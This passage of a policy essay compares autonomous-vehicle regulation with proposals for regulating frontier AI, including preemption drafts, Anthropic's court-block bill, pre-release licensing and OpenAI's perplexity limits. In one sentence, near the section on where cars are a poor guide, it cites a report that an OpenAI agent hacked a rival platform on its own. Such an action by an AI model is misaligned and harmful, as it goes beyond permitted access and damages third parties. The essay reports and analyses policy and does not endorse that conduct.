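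Her evidence on crashes has held up less well. She counted at least 25 deaths linked to AI in vehicles, but that figure combines automated cars with driver assistance. She also wrote that self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. Waymo's later figures suggest that its cars have fewer than human drivers, although the margin of error is wide.

Waymo built a much safer fleet than Cruise under the same federal agency, so weak regulation did not make every company careless. But the government had no way to tell which company was safer before one of them hurt someone.

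Cummings's description of AI in general became outdated fastest. She wrote that language models, the technology behind chatbots, could not cope with missing information, and she mocked people who said machines could already outsmart humans. Three years later, AI was surpassing human abilities in one field after another, as Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A government that had planned around her description would have prepared for the wrong technology. Her advice to hire experts and issue permits still holds up because it was sensible whether AI improved slowly or quickly.

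### Four proposals and the forecasts behind them

It is too early to judge current AI proposals, but each depends on a forecast, and we can say in advance what would prove that forecast wrong.

| Proposal | Forecast behind it | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| House draft, June 2026: override state laws on AI development for three years | Differing state laws will hold developers back, and federal duties will cover the risks in the meantime | Developers comply with several states' laws at little cost, or a serious danger appears that the federal duties miss |
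| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026: evaluators need no license, and only a court can block a model | Private evaluators will find the dangers, and the government will be able to prove them in time | Evaluators pass a model that goes on to do serious harm, or the harm comes before the court rules |
| Licensing or approval before release | Examiners can recognize a dangerous model before the public uses it | Approved models do the kind of harm that examiners tested for, or the harm comes from models that a company has not released |
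| OpenAI's limits on perplexity, November 2026 | How well a model predicts text will keep tracking what it can do | Models that predict text equally well differ widely in ability |

### Overriding state AI laws for three years

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the House draft on June 4. According to Roll Call, it would stop states from regulating the development of AI models but let them regulate how people use the models. Federal duties would replace California, New York and Illinois safety laws for the most advanced models, and state attorneys general could enforce the new standards.

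Those duties would apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each would have to publish its plan for handling catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plan would have to cover security, serious incidents and the risks of using a model inside the company. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

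The draft is better designed than the 2017 House bill on self-driving cars, because it sets federal duties in the same text that removes the state ones. The case for a single national rule is also stronger than it was for robotaxis, because a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere.

Even so, differing state rules mostly raised costs for car companies. California's AB 2013, one of the state laws the draft would override, requires developers to post summaries of their training data. A company could write a second summary for another state without much trouble. Supporters of the override would have a much stronger argument if they could name two state laws that no developer could obey at once.

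Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, objects that the draft would turn a minimum standard for state legislation into a maximum. The distinction between developing a model and using it may protect the states less than it appears to. If people start using a model to write computer viruses, a state could punish them, but it could not require the developer to train the model differently.

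The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the draft, was before the House on July 23. It would require audits and transparency reports from developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In October it was still the main federal bill on the subject. Like other pending bills, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Blocking a model in court

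Politico published Anthropic's draft on October 16, and the company confirmed that it had been circulating the text to lawmakers. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the government could block a model under the draft only if it posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The House draft uses nearly the same numbers, but it requires developers to plan for foreseeable risks of that size, whereas Anthropic's draft lets the government act only when the risk is imminent.

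The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that nothing requires the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

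The draft requires outside evaluators but lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department could not set standards for the evaluators later or define what counts as a safe model.

California could suspend Cruise's permits for misrepresenting safety information alone. Under a law like Anthropic's draft, the state would have had to convince a judge that the cars posed an imminent danger, and Cruise could have kept them on the road during the case.

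The best argument for the draft is that officials might block a model to punish a company they dislike. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote it with that fear in mind, having itself been the target of a "capricious executive branch". The history of autonomous vehicle permits is only mildly reassuring, because California seldom suspended them but another agency might be less restrained. A law could address both unsafe models and political abuse by letting the department suspend a model at once and requiring it to justify the suspension in court within days.

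Anthropic said it would revise its draft AI safety bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. On November 30 Amodei published an outline for legislation that includes testing, auditing and a legal limit on how fast AI may be used to improve AI. The revised bill will be a better guide to what the company wants, because an outline is easier to agree with than a bill.

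### Approval before release

No federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. The FRONTIER Act would set licensing requirements for the evaluators. Amodei's outline comes closer to pre-release approval, since it would require testing and place outside evaluators inside the companies, but it would amount to approval only if someone could block a release.

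An examiner would face the problem that Kalra and Paddock found with cars. Suppose a regulator wants 95 percent confidence that a model does something catastrophic less than once in ten million uses. By their arithmetic, the model would have to get through about 30 million trials without a catastrophe. Running that many trials is far easier than driving a car 275 million miles, but making them realistic is difficult. Driving is a single task, yet no test course could come close to covering it, and nobody can list all the things that people will ask a general-purpose model to do.

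Permits for autonomous cars were useful mainly after the cars were on the road, and NHTSA can likewise adjust Zoox's permission as it learns more. An AI license would probably do more good as a permission the government could later restrict than as a test at release.

A license tied to release could also come too late. An unfinished car doesn't endanger pedestrians, but a developer can use an unreleased model to help build a more capable one, which can then help build the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build others, and Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on Reuters reporting. The House draft would also address some of these dangers, because it covers risks from internal use.

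### A limit on perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that it gave to the pieces that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right answer a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, because companies measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

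In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. At the end of the month OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

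Perplexity is attractive as a measure because anyone with the model and the same text would get the same result, as American law requires of a car safety standard. Pachocki proposed it even though, he wrote, the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

However, the event that would overturn the forecast has already happened. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which models practice tasks and are rewarded for success. Pachocki acknowledged that his measure leaves out such advances.

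Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, built his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), around the same point. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. A cap on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

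A company could also cheat a limit on how well its models predict text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text worse than other models with the same abilities, and so stay within the limit. California's yearly count of how often self-driving systems switched off had a similar weakness.

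Larsen and his co-writers still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and would make it one part of a broader system for slowing AI down. That seems right. A sudden fall in perplexity is a good reason for regulators to examine a model more closely, but they should keep checking models even when perplexity is high.

By December 4 both companies had published their figures, and Kaplan had offered to work on shared measures. They had not agreed on a limit.

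### Where cars are a poor guide

The early forecasts about cars mostly erred by expecting them too soon, which made waiting cheap until about 2020.

AI forecasts can err in the other direction. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) studied OpenAI's figures for METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit seven years away at the old pace was therefore one year away at the new one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei cited the much faster progress since the summer as a reason to slow down. An agency that took as long to decide on AI rules as NHTSA took to decide on the brake pedal would be regulating models that were no longer in use.

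Cars also crash one at a time and in public. Injuries were common enough for researchers to measure Waymo's safety, and even Uber's and Cruise's worst crashes each hurt one person. That method can't work for the disasters in the House draft, because a government would have to wait for several events with more than 50 casualties each before it could calculate a rate, and that would be much too late.

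Smaller incidents may give some warning. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 newspaper report that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself. But the public may learn of an AI incident only if a company discloses it, whereas police can find a crashed car on the road.

Recalls also work differently for advanced AI. When Waymo's software has a fault, the company can fix every car in its fleet. A developer can also fix a model that runs on its own computers, but not a stolen copy or one it has let the public download. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the fact no longer manages risk effectively once AI acts on its own.

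They also warn against generalizing from vehicles, because governments test and certify self-driving cars for one activity, while AI agents are general-purpose. Responsibility is also harder to assign than with a robotaxi company, because one company may train an AI model, another adapt it and a third use it. The developer knows the model's weaknesses and the customers know how they will use it, but neither has the other's information.

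Finally, unlike a robotaxi, which rarely leaves its home city, a model can do harm in countries whose governments had no say in its release. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He thinks the United States and China would probably have to agree to slow down, because the United States is not that far ahead. American car policy did not depend on China in this way, although the industry often said it did.

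The comparison between autonomous vehicles and advanced AI works better for the governments involved than for the technologies. Congress, federal agencies and state legislatures are handling both with the same deadlock, understaffing and delay, and AI does not make it easier to pass bills or hire engineers.

### Advice that survives a wrong forecast

In 2016 some people thought it was too soon for any AI policy. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had told the BBC it was "much too early to think about regulation". Brundage and Bryson (2016), in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, replied that governments already had an AI policy, including research funding, patent law, liability rules and driverless-car laws. They pointed out that policy includes far more than restrictions, and can matter most while a technology is young.

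Kalra and Paddock reached a compatible view of cars that year, proposing a form of adaptive regulation in which the government plans from the start to revise its rules as evidence comes in. Both papers reject the choice between a complete rulebook and no rules. Neither plan needs an accurate forecast, which is an advantage because the forecasts turned out to be inaccurate.

An adviser can make this kind of revision easier by making forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong. In the R Street Institute article, Frazier and Thierer write that more than 20 percent of cars sold in China by 2030 will be driverless, which anyone can check in 2031. A prediction that heavy regulation will harm innovation can't be checked because it has no date or number.

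Advice to wait should also name the event that would end the wait. RAND tried this for cars with its average-driver rule, but when the first decisions had to be made, nobody could measure whether the rule's condition had been met. A trigger for AI should use something a government can already observe. For example, a law could require a review whenever log-perplexity fell twice as fast in a year as in the year before. That trigger would have gone off in 2026, without anyone having to predict the date.

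A government can't observe much unless companies have to report to it. Even NHTSA's compulsory crash reports had a serious gap, because most companies did not publish enough mileage data to calculate crash rates. An AI law should therefore require companies to report both what went wrong and how much people were using the system at the time, since ten serious incidents are alarming in a thousand uses but may not be in a billion.

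The most durable advice gives regulators powers that are useful whichever forecast proves right. California's power to suspend a permit, for example, is useful whether or not a car needs a driver, while NHTSA's 2013 advice to keep a specially licensed driver in the seat made sense only as long as the cars needed one.

An AI regulator might similarly be able to suspend a model when its developer misleads officials, or when an incident reveals a danger nobody had tested for. If the models turned out to be safe, the regulator would seldom use this power. Anthropic's draft does badly on this test because only Congress could strengthen it later. Nat Purser, of the AI auditing group AVERI, made a similar point to critics of the draft, saying that if Congress displaces state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can evolve (Hashim).

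### Who gains from expiry dates and delay

A rule with an expiry date forces lawmakers to look at it again. The foot-brake requirement had no such date, and it outlasted the assumption behind it by years. But established companies can usually cope with expiry dates better than new ones, because they have lobbyists to shape each renewal and enough money to survive not knowing what the next version will require. Zoox's exemption runs out in two years, but Zoox has Amazon's backing. A start-up without such a backer may struggle to raise money for a product with a similar time limit.

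Delay can favor incumbents as well. California's requirement of a million test miles for driverless trucks costs a small company proportionately far more than a large one. A state that demanded proof of safety from real roads would today let in Waymo and hardly anyone else. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next would be easier for a company that already had a popular product to sell. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced its own 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not seem to expect the delay to hurt the company.

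The objection applies to some limits more than others. A cap on perplexity would stop the leading company first and give its rivals time to catch up. The House draft's $500 million threshold would exempt small developers, although a small company could build a dangerous model.

Lawmakers can also choose which parts of a law expire. Congress has failed to pass a law on automated vehicles since 2017, so any rule that needs Congress to renew it is likely to lapse. Companies that dislike a duty to report accidents would only have to wait for it to expire, while supporters of a ban on state laws would have to persuade Congress that the ban was worth keeping. An expiry date therefore suits the House draft's override of state law much better than its safety duties. A regulator could instead review the safety duties on a schedule and leave each one in force until it had decided on a replacement.
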